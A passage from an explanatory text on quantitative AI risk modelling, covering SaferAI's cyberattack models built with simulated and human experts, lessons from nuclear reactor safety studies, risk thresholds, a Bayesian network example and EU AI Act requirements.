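The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison between simulated and human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the model multiplies the factors. If the simulated experts put the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage each 60% lower, their total would be 94% lower, a 16-fold difference. The human experts actually expected a much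 larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

Unlike the human panel as a whole, the simulated experts sometimes erred by predicting less risk from a more capable AI, even though their instructions said that it could do everything the weaker one could. They also disagreed less than the humans did, which is unsurprising because all five were the same model with different instructions. A second round of estimates did not improve their answers.

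Murray and colleagues report further tests in their paper on the method. The simulated experts could tell hard Cybench tasks from easy ones, and their estimates rose when the attacker was more skilled or the defences weaker. Their reasoning closely matched that of one of two groups of human experts. These tests show that the answers are fairly coherent, but none compares them with real attacks. Nobody knows whether the human panel was right either, so the simulated experts' lower totals could be more accurate.

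### From estimates to a range of damage

The last step is to combine everyone's estimates without losing their uncertainty. The researchers first turn each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities they use a version of it called the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*:

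Mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

With limits of 1 and 40 groups and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. It is above 10 because the range extends much further upwards than downwards. (In the baseline, 1 and 40 are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the limits of the fitted distribution are wider.)

The researchers then use Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the calculation many times with random inputs:

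1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
3. Calculate the yearly damage.
4. Repeat, and look at the spread of the results.

Taking all the values in a run from one expert keeps that expert's estimates together. Averaging the experts' answers for each factor before combining the factors could make the total too low, as it could with a chain of probabilities.

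The resulting spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies between attacks. If a few attacks do most of the harm, experts who think about a typical attack will probably underestimate the average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

### What the models found

With AI at the level of late 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about victims. With AI that saturates both benchmarks, expected damage was higher still. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more.

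The team chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, so we can't infer from an increase in seven of nine how many kinds of cyberattack AI makes worse. In eight of the scenarios, the effect of AI was estimated only by simulated experts. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and considers comparisons between scenarios and factors more useful.

#### Which factors drive the increase

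To divide the increase among the four factors, the researchers use the Shapley value, as in the pedestrian-detector example. In a model that only multiplies, the order of the changes stops mattering if they work with logarithms. Each factor's share is then proportional to the logarithm of its own increase:

Share of factor *i* = ln(gainᵢ) ÷ Σ |ln(gain)|

For example, if AI doubles the number of groups and quadruples the chance of success, damage rises eightfold. Since ln 4 is twice ln 2, the number of groups accounts for a third of the increase and the chance of success for two thirds. A factor that falls gets a negative share.

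None of the four factors dominated across the nine scenarios, and a factor that mattered most in one could be unimportant in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected more attacks to bring a higher risk of arrest. The attack stages that stood out were initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact. Even these varied a lot between scenarios, so the results don't point to a single safeguard that would work against every kind of attack.

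The paired scenarios tested whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger victims. There was no clear sign of this for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking small firms rose while the number attacking large ones barely changed. The evidence was mixed for electricity companies, where the number of attackers grew more for large companies but successful attacks grew more for small ones.

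#### Why uncertainty grows

In almost every scenario, the range of possible damage widened as AI became more capable. The human experts had some evidence of what the AI of 2025 could do, but they had to imagine what criminals would do with a system that could solve every task. Their estimates for small-firm ransomware were so skewed that at least three quarters of the simulated totals were below the mean.

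#### Two apparent decreases

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI at the level of late 2025 seemed to reduce the damage. According to the simulated experts, it would slow skilled attackers down and sometimes mislead them. This could happen for a while, but a top state unit would presumably notice and stop using the tool, and the simulated experts acknowledged that such a unit could limit the problem.

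Murray and colleagues suggest a second, purely statistical explanation. The simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline for a factor has a range of 1 to 40, a most likely value of 10 and a mean of 13.5. A simulated expert who expects no change might again give 10 as the most likely value, but with a range of 8 to 12. The mean would then fall by 26%, to 10, even though the most likely value is the same. If this happened to all four factors, expected damage would fall by 70%.

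The two decreases are therefore probably at least partly artefacts. The same effect lowered individual factors in three other scenarios, where increases in other factors outweighed it, so some of the reported increases may be too small. One way to avoid the problem is to ask how many times higher or lower each factor would be with AI, and multiply the whole baseline distribution by the answer. An answer of "no change" would then leave the mean where it was.

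### Attackers and defenders who respond

The models treat the four factors as independent once the level of AI is fixed, but a more profitable crime attracts more criminals. If AI doubled the success rate of ransomware attacks, the model's estimate of the damage would double. If the extra income also attracted twice as many groups, the actual damage would quadruple. Experts may have allowed for this when they estimated the number of groups, but the model doesn't show whether they did. A copula could represent the link between the success rate and the number of groups, although the experts would also have to estimate how strong that link is.

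The probability of success at each stage of an attack assumes that the attackers succeeded at the previous stage, so the model doesn't treat the stages as independent. But every stage ends in complete success or complete failure, so the model can't represent an attacker who gets in clumsily, leaves traces and is therefore more likely to be caught later.

The estimates also assume that defences stay fixed. The researchers justify this by saying that attackers probably adopt new tools faster than defenders do. That is reasonable over a few months, but less so for AI that saturates both benchmarks. By the time such AI exists, software companies can use it to find and repair their own vulnerabilities, and firms that have suffered heavy losses will have spent more on security. If stronger defences halved the success rate in the example above, the fourfold increase would become twofold. The estimates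 for AI that saturates the benchmarks combine future attackers with the defences of 2025, so they are best read as a warning of what could happen if nobody responded.

The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, either because they can get around its safeguards or because they use a model whose weights are public. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability of getting access once safeguards improve. If safeguards kept half of the groups from using the AI, and those groups kept attacking without it as before, the extra damage would fall by about half. A developer would need this factor to work out how much damage its safeguards prevent.

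### Narrow questions or one overall question

Some critics doubt that experts should estimate all these factors. They would describe a new AI model to cybersecurity experts in as much detail as possible and ask directly how much damage attacks will do in a year. Experts can then allow for criminals who seek the most profitable attacks, companies that improve their defences and governments that intervene, all of which a fixed formula leaves out unless somebody adds them. The critics also argue that a description of what a model can do is more informative than its score on two benchmarks, especially for the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

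SaferAI's researchers reply that their experts found narrow questions easier to think about. They cite older studies in which breaking a question into parts gave better estimates, though they admit this may not carry over to AI. They also worry that experts asked for a total would each imagine a different attack, so nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the risk or had answered different questions. Defenders also can't tell from a single total which stage to strengthen.

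Agreement on narrow questions does not reassure the critics. They argue that if experts agree on every part and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that the formula hides this disagreement because its designers have already decided how to combine the parts. Murray and colleagues concede part of this in their paper on the method. They say that splitting a question forces the modeller to specify particular routes and inevitably miss others, and that experts may picture different mechanisms even when they answer the same narrow question. Jackson and colleagues list the right level of detail as an open question for AI risk modelling in general.

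The critics seem to have the better argument about the total, since the responses that the formula omits could easily change it severalfold. The detailed model is more useful for finding out where experts disagree and which stages deserve attention. An analyst could test both approaches by giving experts the same written scenario, asking them to estimate both the parts and the total, and asking them to explain any large difference. SaferAI has so far lacked the time and money to do this, but its researchers would like to ask for both kinds of estimate and use the overall ones to correct the detailed models.

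## Checking a risk model against events

Nobody has compared the estimates from SaferAI's human or simulated experts with real attacks. Such a comparison could test whether a model's totals are accurate, whether it ranks causes correctly, and whether its results hold up when the inputs change. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

The hospital group's first risk table, for example, gave 1.5 serious harms a year, but staff reported six in one year, so the total was probably too low. The estimate was based on the assumption that pharmacists check doses against separate data. The table still ranked outdated data above misread units as a cause of harm, and the corrected table has the same order, so a manager who used the first table to decide what to fix would have made the right choice.

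The first table's results are only partly stable. The total varies fivefold across the plausible range of the pharmacists' catch rate, but the order of the two causes stays the same as long as the pharmacists catch both kinds of error equally well.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power has the longest record of checking risk models against events. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission started a study of the danger to the public from accidents at commercial reactors. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, led it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project in 1975 and published the results that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. The study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex system.

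Rasmussen's team had to calculate the risk because there was so little operating experience. American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. By the rule of three, that record could show only that the rate was probably below 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

The team broke the reactor down into subsystems, estimated how often each would fail, and combined the results along the sequences of failures that end in a core melt. To estimate the harm, they worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. These were the main results:

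| Event | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| At least 10 early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| At least 100 early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 1,000 early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The early deaths exclude cancers that appear years later, which the team estimated separately. The team thought its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five. The study's executive summary, the part most people read, compared the 1,000-death accident to a meteor strike that killed as many people in an American population centre.

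#### The regulator withdraws part of its support

After complaints in Congress about the summary, the NRC appointed a review group that included both critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain the stated error range was too narrow, but could not say by how much.

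The reviewers thought the estimate could be too low, because Rasmussen's team might have missed some pathways and had not dealt adequately with common causes. But it could also be too high, because the team had often chosen cautious values for uncertain inputs and had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The reviewers also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes add almost nothing to the risk. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Harold Lewis, who chaired the group, said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated the uncertainty.

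The reviewers had trouble following the calculations and called the study "inscrutable". They also criticised the study team for evading some valid comments on the draft. This matters for any model of rare events, because outside review may be its only test for many years.

The NRC accepted the criticisms in a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on January 18, 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it supported wider use of the method and allowed its staff to use the study's probabilities to compare designs or accident sequences if they took the criticisms into account.

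### What Three Mile Island confirmed

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, which left the fuel partly uncovered.

The *Reactor Safety Study* had identified all three elements of this accident as important contributors to risk: "transients" (disturbances that require a shutdown), small coolant leaks, and human error. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Official investigators recommended that the NRC use probabilistic risk assessment, which it had used little until then.

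This is good evidence for the ranking, because the ranking predates the accident by years. But it is only one accident, and the categories are broad. "Human error" in particular would fit many accidents.

The accident was much weaker evidence about the total rate of core melts. If American reactors had run for 400 reactor-years by then, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied a 2% chance of at least one core melt. At the top of the study's error range, the chance was about 10%. An analyst could reasonably have called the accident bad luck or a sign that the estimate was too low.

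### Models and accident statistics since then

After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, several analysts divided the number of reactor accidents in the world by the number of reactor-years. Their rates were well above those from the industry's models. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, gave the NRC staff's side of the argument and collected both kinds of estimate. Most refer to core damage, which is slightly less severe than a core melt:

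| Basis of the estimate | Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Three Fukushima reactors, among reactors with similar containment | 20 |
| 11 accidents worldwide, including early and experimental reactors | 8 |
| Six accidents worldwide, leaving out doubtful cases | 4 |
| Three accidents worldwide, counting Fukushima once | 2 |
| Three Mile Island, among US reactors of the same broad type | 3 |
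| Risk models of 61 US reactors | 0.04 to 1, with a median of 0.5 |

The median estimate from the American models is 1 in 20,000, exactly the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure for a core melt. Siu and colleagues call a similar match in the national totals largely a coincidence. The later models include earthquakes, floods and fires, for which the 1975 study gave no numerical estimates, and the plants have changed a lot since then.

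#### The case against the models

If the true rate were 0.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years everywhere, we would expect about 0.8 accidents in the 15,400 reactor-years in which six were counted. The chance of six or more would be less than 1 in 6,000. Critics also pointed out that the models had not predicted the sequence of events at Fukushima, where a tsunami cut off power to several reactors at once.

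Modellers can also leave out whole sources of harm. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2000) objected that plant risk assessments covered damage to the reactor core but not to the used fuel stored in pools on site, and called the results overly optimistic. Rasmussen's team had considered used fuel and judged large releases from it unlikely, but a model of a particular plant that leaves out the pools can't show whether that judgement holds there.

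#### The case for the models

Siu and colleagues reply that the accident statistics treat all reactors as identical and unchanging. The worldwide count combines Chernobyl, a Soviet design, with American plants that have different equipment, sites and regulators. It also combines reactors from before Three Mile Island with reactors that owners later modified because of it. Even among American plants, the models' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

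The three Fukushima meltdowns were not independent either, because they had the same cause. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the total falls from six to four, and the chance of at least four accidents at the models' rate is 0.8%. Leaving out Fermi 1, an experimental reactor in Michigan, reduces the total to three and raises the chance to about 4%. That is still low, but these two choices about how to count have together increased the probability by a factor of almost 300.

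The American record alone does not contradict the models. At a rate of 0.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in the country's 3,840 reactor-years was about 17%. There was one accident, from which Siu and colleagues estimate that the true rate is plausibly between 0.1 and 8 per 10,000. That range includes the models' median. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.5 per 10,000, a fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for 600 years without an accident.

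Parts of the models are easier to check. The failure rates that modellers use for pumps, valves and other components generally agree with operating records, which is reassuring but expected, because modellers derive the rates from such records. The NRC compared the models with experience for five types of safety system as a whole. The models were reasonably consistent with experience for four types, and there was too little data on the fifth. Early modellers used expert judgement to estimate how often accident sequences would begin, and those estimates were too high.

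#### Weighing the record

The statistics give good reason to doubt that the models' rate applies to reactors worldwide, but they can't show whether it is right for American plants today. The models have a better record at finding weak points. Rasmussen's team found that a check valve was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and plant owners dealt with the problem. In the 1980s, models showed the danger of a total loss of power, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to cope with one for a limited time. A total loss of power also disabled cooling at Fukushima, although the modellers had not foreseen how it would happen there.

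Modellers also tend to learn of missing pathways from accidents or later studies. They developed detailed fire models after the Browns Ferry fire. After a French study found that the risk could be as high at low power or during shutdown as at full power, they began to study those conditions too. The rankings therefore seem useful but incomplete, and the true uncertainty in the totals is probably wider than the published ranges. Those ranges often span a factor of ten or more, but they typically cover only uncertain inputs, not mistakes in the structure of the model.

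### Testing AI models before a disaster

Experts at a 2026 workshop held by Jackson and colleagues considered validation one of the least developed parts of AI risk modeling. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that people most want to model have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Modelers therefore can't wait for a record comparable to the several thousand reactor-years of experience with nuclear power. The participants did not agree on a standard of proof, but they discussed several partial checks.

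**Backtesting** means running a model on past conditions and comparing its output with what happened. For example, an analyst could enter the AI capabilities of 2024 into a cyberattack model and compare the result with that year's losses. Sources disagree widely about those losses, so a model could match one source and be far from another. The losses also can't test the model if the modellers used them to build it, so the modellers need to set some data aside or record a forecast before the data exist.

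**Controlled trials** can test a single component. Researchers give only some novices access to an AI model, then compare how many in each group complete a task. The virus-related laboratory trial did this and showed that forecasters had greatly overestimated how much AI would help. Any risk model that used their forecast for that step would have needed correction. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing trial results with a risk model's estimates before adding the results to the model, because afterwards the estimates will match them automatically. A trial can't check the whole pathway, though. Volunteers in an eight-week experiment may not behave like criminals, and the trial doesn't measure how many criminals there are.

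**Sensitivity analysis** changes one input at a time to see how much the result changes. In the baseline for ransomware against small firms, the number of criminal groups could be anywhere from 1 to 40, and varying it across that range changes the estimated damage by a factor of 40. Raising the success rate for getting into a network from 50% to 70% changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.4. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore study the number of groups first. The workshop also discussed checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts' estimates are used. An order that stays the same could still be wrong, because all the experts may share a mistake or the model may lack an important factor.

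**Comparing several models** can show whether a conclusion depends on one team's choices. Suppose one model puts yearly damage at $10 million and another at $80 million, but both find that faster software repairs would prevent more harm than staff training. The total remains very uncertain, but the agreement strengthens the case for repairing software first. Jackson and colleagues think this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. That is true only if the models are reasonably independent. Two teams that use the same benchmark and consult the same experts will probably agree even when both are wrong.

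Weather forecasters average their models, giving more weight to those with better records. Jackson and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. But forecasters can check their models against the weather every day, and nobody has comparable results for weighting models of an AI catastrophe. An unweighted average would avoid choosing one model, but it could combine a good model with several bad ones.

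#### When to update

A model that passes these checks can still go out of date. Workshop participants wanted modellers to keep a list of the assumptions behind each input, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. New evidence would then trigger a review, for example if:

- a developer releases a much more capable model
- investigators document a new kind of attack
- a new evaluation changes an estimate
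- an assumption turns out to be false

This makes more sense than a yearly review, which could come months too late or waste effort when nothing has changed, but somebody has to watch for the triggers. Some of the best evidence, such as logs of how attackers use an AI model, belongs to the AI companies, and participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep its risk models current.

### Why selected pathways give a lower bound

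Any practical model covers only some of the ways harm could happen. If the pathways don't overlap, the true total is:

Total risk = risk from the modelled pathways + risk from all other pathways

The last term can't be negative, so the modelled part is a lower bound on the total. The hospital group's dosing errors cost an expected $1.05 million a year. When the group added the faulty software update to its model, the modelled cost rose to $3.05 million, although nothing at the hospitals had changed. Adding a third pathway would raise it again.

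Workshop participants thought that many current AI risk models may be lower bounds in this sense. However, the bound holds only if the estimates for the modelled pathways are not too high. If the group had overestimated the cost of its dosing errors by $3 million a year, its figure for that one pathway would exceed the true total for both pathways.

The lower-bound argument also doesn't apply to uplift, because AI can reduce the harm on some pathways, for example by helping companies repair their software. Suppose AI adds $50 million of damage a year on the modelled pathways and prevents $70 million on the others. The net effect is a $20 million reduction, so the $50 million estimated for the modelled pathways is not a lower bound on the net uplift.

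A lower bound can show that a risk is large enough to need attention. It can't show that a risk is small.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 provides only a very weak test of SaferAI's nine cyberattack models. A higher official count would fit their general prediction that AI increases the damage, but it would also fit figures ten times higher or lower than theirs.

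Checking the models against official counts is hard mainly because the two measure different things. A data-protection authority's count of breaches, for instance, covers only those that organisations discovered and reported. It normally leaves out failed attacks and provides little information about the financial damage or whether the attacker used AI. Each of SaferAI's models estimates the damage from just one kind of attack.

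Suppose organisations report 3,000 breaches a year. The baseline for ransomware against small firms implies about 66 ransoms a year. If AI doubled the number of ransoms and every case appeared in the count, total breaches would rise by only about 2%. A much larger rise would have to come mostly from other kinds of attack, so an analyst couldn't use it to confirm or refute the ransomware estimate. The analyst would also have to update the published figures before comparing them with events, because they describe the AI of late 2025.

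A fair test would need a forecast, such as the number of small firms that will pay a ransom in the next six months, with the source of the count and the definition of a single attack set in advance. To test the estimated effect of AI as well, investigators would have to find out which attackers used it. Jackson and colleagues think that as this gets harder, controlled trials may eventually be the only way to measure uplift.

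#### What a sudden change does to old data

A jump in the rate of attacks is more immediately a problem for anyone who estimates frequencies from past years. Suppose attacks of some kind occur 10 times a month for three years, then 40 times a month for two months:

| Data used | Attacks | Months | Estimated rate per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 months | 440 | 38 | 11.6 | 10.5–12.7 |
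| Last two months | 80 | 2 | 40 | 32–50 |

The estimate from all the data has the narrower interval, but it differs from the current rate by a factor of more than three. The formula for the interval assumes a constant rate, so adding old data makes the estimate look more precise while moving it further from the current rate. After a full year at the new rate, the average over all 48 months would still be only 17.5.

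An analyst can reduce the problem by giving old data less weight. If the three earlier years count as only one month of evidence, with 10 attacks, the estimate after two months at the new rate is (10 + 80) ÷ 3, or 30 a month. To choose the weight, the analyst has to judge how much has changed, and the counts alone aren't enough for that. The NRC's staff made the same objection to accident statistics that pool reactors from different decades, and AI systems change much faster than reactors.

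A fourfold jump is obvious within a month, but a smaller one is not. With an average of 10 attacks a month, chance alone produces 15 or more in about one month in 12. Two such months in a row would happen by chance only about 0.7% of the time, if the attacks are independent. If the two months had 30 attacks in total and 12 came from one group's campaign, the evidence for a lasting change would be much weaker.

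Reporting can change at the same time. If the number of attacks doubles and publicity makes victims twice as likely to report them, the number of reports quadruples. The analyst also can't tell from two months of data whether the new rate will last, because defenders may catch up or more attackers may copy the method. Both the old average and a straight line through the last two months are therefore poor forecasts. Until more data arrive, a wide range that covers both possibilities reflects this uncertainty better.

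## Using a risk model to decide

A wide range of estimates is enough for a decision if every value in it favours the same option. But a model only helps someone choose if its output differs between the options. The hospital group's first risk table gives 1.5 serious harms a year whether or not the group buys separate reference data for its pharmacists, because it sets the share of errors they miss at 5% no matter which data they consult. A manager relying on that table would see no reason to buy the data. In the corrected table, pharmacists without separate data consult the same outdated data as the AI system, which gives 10.5 harms a year without the purchase and 1.5 with it.

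### Ranking safeguards

Suppose the hospital group can choose between four safeguards, and each serious harm costs it $100,000:

| Safeguard | Cost per year | Serious harms left | Harms prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, current reference data for pharmacists | $300,000 | 1.5 | 9 | $600,000 |
| Correcting the shared data | $500,000 | 0.5 | 10 | $500,000 |
| Halving the misread units | $10,000 | 10.25 | 0.25 | $15,000 |
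| A second pharmacist who uses the same data | $1.5 million | 9.5 | 1 | −$1.4 million |

Correcting the shared data prevents the most harm, but giving the pharmacists their own reference data saves the most money. Halving the number of misread units hardly changes the total, but it is cheap enough to be worth doing. An analyst can't just add up the benefits of each safeguard, because they overlap. Once the pharmacists have their own reference data, correcting the shared data prevents one further harm a year instead of ten.

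The ranking also depends on the value of preventing a harm. Correcting the shared data costs $200,000 more than separate reference data and prevents one more harm, so it is the better choice if the group values preventing a serious harm at more than $200,000. The $100,000 covers only treatment and compensation. If 5% of serious harms are fatal and a death is valued at $10 million, the deaths alone add $500,000 to the average cost of a serious harm, and correcting the data ranks first.

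### Deciding what to measure next

The same calculation shows how much a measurement is worth. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 40% chance that the pharmacists use the outdated data. Buying separate reference data will save a net $600,000 if they do and waste $300,000 if they don't. Buying the reference data without checking therefore saves an average of $60,000 (0.4 × $600,000 − 0.6 × $300,000).

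If the manager found out first, the group would buy the data only when it was needed and would save an average of $240,000. Finding out is therefore worth up to $180,000. An audit that planted errors from the outdated data and counted how many the pharmacists caught would probably cost far less. A study of whether misread units cause 80 or 120 errors a year would be worth nothing for this decision, because the reference data would save the same amount either way.

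The largest uncertainty in a model is not always the one to study first. In SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms, the number of criminal groups could be from 1 to 40. But if one safeguard halves the attackers' success rate and another cuts it by a fifth, the first prevents more harm however many groups there are. The number of groups does matter when deciding whether either safeguard is worth its cost.

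In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest that different uses of a risk model need different evidence. A lower bound or a rough sense of direction may be enough to rank safeguards, but showing that a risk is below a limit requires cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

### Thresholds in units of harm

A risk threshold is a level of risk, fixed in advance, above which an activity must stop or change. The hospital group might decide to suspend its drafting system if it expects more than two serious harms a year. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes several levels of expected harm, each with its own required safeguards. A level could be an X% chance of a harm of size Y, measured in lives or money.

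A capability threshold instead specifies what a model can do. It is easier to apply because the developer only has to run a test, not estimate what attackers or users will do. But a test of the drafting system would give the same score whichever data the pharmacists used, so the system would fall on the same side of a capability threshold whether it caused 1.5 or 10.5 harms a year.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the cyber thresholds in developers' safety frameworks as they stood in late 2025. Most were verbal and relied on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few frameworks included numbers:

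| Developer | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | A tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find new vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure | Cost of an attack |
| Meta | Vulnerabilities that would take expert teams a month or more to find | Difficulty |
| OpenAI (2023 draft, later dropped) | More than twice the productivity on key cyber tasks | Attackers' speed |
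| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Severity |

None of these numbers is a probability of harm. Many frameworks also compare a new model with existing AI models instead of with a world without AI, so small increases can add up. Suppose a framework lets each model cause up to 25% more harm than the one before. If five successive models each caused 20% more harm than the last, all five would pass, and the harm would end up about 2.5 times as high.

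California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition specifies a severity but no probability, so it leaves open whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident is "material". Large developers must publish how they set and assess their own thresholds.

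The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark for its safety goals. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met this benchmark would average one core-damage accident a century.

Touzet and colleagues explain that nuclear risk models have three levels: the frequency of core damage, the probability that radioactive material escapes, and the effects on people and the environment. A limit on core damage, which is only a step towards harm, avoids the uncertainty of the other two levels, but it is the same for a reactor beside a city as for one in a desert. A similar limit for AI could apply to how often attackers get past a model's safeguards and complete a dangerous task.

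#### Which number to compare

An estimate is usually a range, so a threshold needs a rule for which part of the range to compare with it. If pharmacists check against separate data, the hospital group's central estimate is 1.5 serious harms a year, but the figure could be from 0.6 to 3 because the catch rate is uncertain. The system would meet a limit of two harms a year if the group used the central estimate, but not if it used the upper one.

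Banks often set limits with value-at-risk, the loss they expect not to exceed in, say, 95% of periods. Touzet and colleagues note that this doesn't measure how bad losses could be in the other 5%. The hospital group's dosing errors cost about $1.05 million a year, while a faulty update would cost $200 million once a century. A 95% value-at-risk limit would leave out the update, because it happens in only 1% of years. The average loss in the worst 5% of years, which banks call expected shortfall, would be about $41 million.

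Limits for individual companies may also allow too much risk in total. If ten developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 100 a year. Caputo and colleagues therefore want governments to track the combined risk from all developers.

### A Bayesian network for thresholds

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to estimate whether a model has crossed a threshold. They start with a threshold written in words, under which AI must not change attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, or cause a "rapid or dramatic shift" in threats. They split this threshold into variables for the network and take the probabilities from tests, incident data and expert judgement. The network then gives a probability for each level of risk, such as "low", "medium", "high" and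 "intolerable".

Their worked example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Its variables include how well the AI writes and how well email filters work, and its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. In a 2024 study, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

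An analyst can combine expert judgement with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small trial. Suppose an expert expects 30% of employees to click, and the analyst counts this as six clicks among 20 employees. If a real trial then finds 54 clicks among 100 employees, the combined estimate is 60 out of 120, or 50%. Giving the expert's estimate more weight means that it takes more data to change the combined estimate.

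A simplified network with invented numbers shows how the result could guide a decision. Each cell gives the probability that the risk is intolerable:

| | Strong filters (70% likely) | Weak filters (30% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes expert-level phishing (30% likely) | 20% | 60% |
| AI does not (70% likely) | 2% | 10% |

Weighting the four cells by how likely they are gives a 13% overall probability of intolerable risk. If the model then fails a safety test that flags 90% of expert-level systems but also 20% of weaker ones, the chance that it is expert-level rises from 30% to 66%, and the probability of intolerable risk rises to 23%. If defenders then raise the chance of strong filters to 95%, the probability of intolerable risk falls to 15%. Under a rule to restrict the model when this probability exceeds 20%, the developer would have to restrict it after the test but could lift the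 restriction once the filters improved. Under a capability threshold, better filters would not change the decision.

A sensitivity analysis of the network can also rank defences by how much each one lowers this probability. The network can be used to reason backwards too. In the first version of this example, if the risk turned out to be intolerable, there would be a 76% chance that the AI was writing expert-level phishing.

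The proposal is far from ready for use. Jackson and colleagues offer an illustrative network that hasn't been calibrated, and they acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into the probabilities it needs. Some of the evidence is also hard to interpret. An industry group counted four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, but 2020 was well before chatbots became popular, so AI can't explain all of the increase. Security companies may also exaggerate threats to sell their products.

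A more basic problem is that "intolerable" is undefined. Jackson and colleagues say that its meaning is a decision for society, not a statistical question. Until society decides, a 23% probability of intolerable risk is no clearer than the verbal threshold it came from. Defining the levels in units of harm, such as more than $1 billion in losses a year, would fix this. The network would then have to include the number of attacks and the damage from each, as SaferAI's cyber models do.

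### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter came from working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, offers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Developers who sign it make these promises for each systemic risk:

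- to write risk scenarios (Measure 2.2)
- to model the risk with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art" (Measure 3.3)
- to estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4)
- to define measurable risk tiers, and to decide with a safety margin whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1)
- to proceed with the model only if it is (Measure 4.2)

A developer could follow all five measures without stating how much harm it would accept. An estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate", and the tiers must refer to the model's capabilities but need not include risk estimates. The safety margin is useful because it has to allow for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements in its capabilities and safeguards that fail.

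The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin a year later.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. It requires providers to identify and estimate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The article sets no thresholds itself, but it requires providers to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance and test their systems against them.

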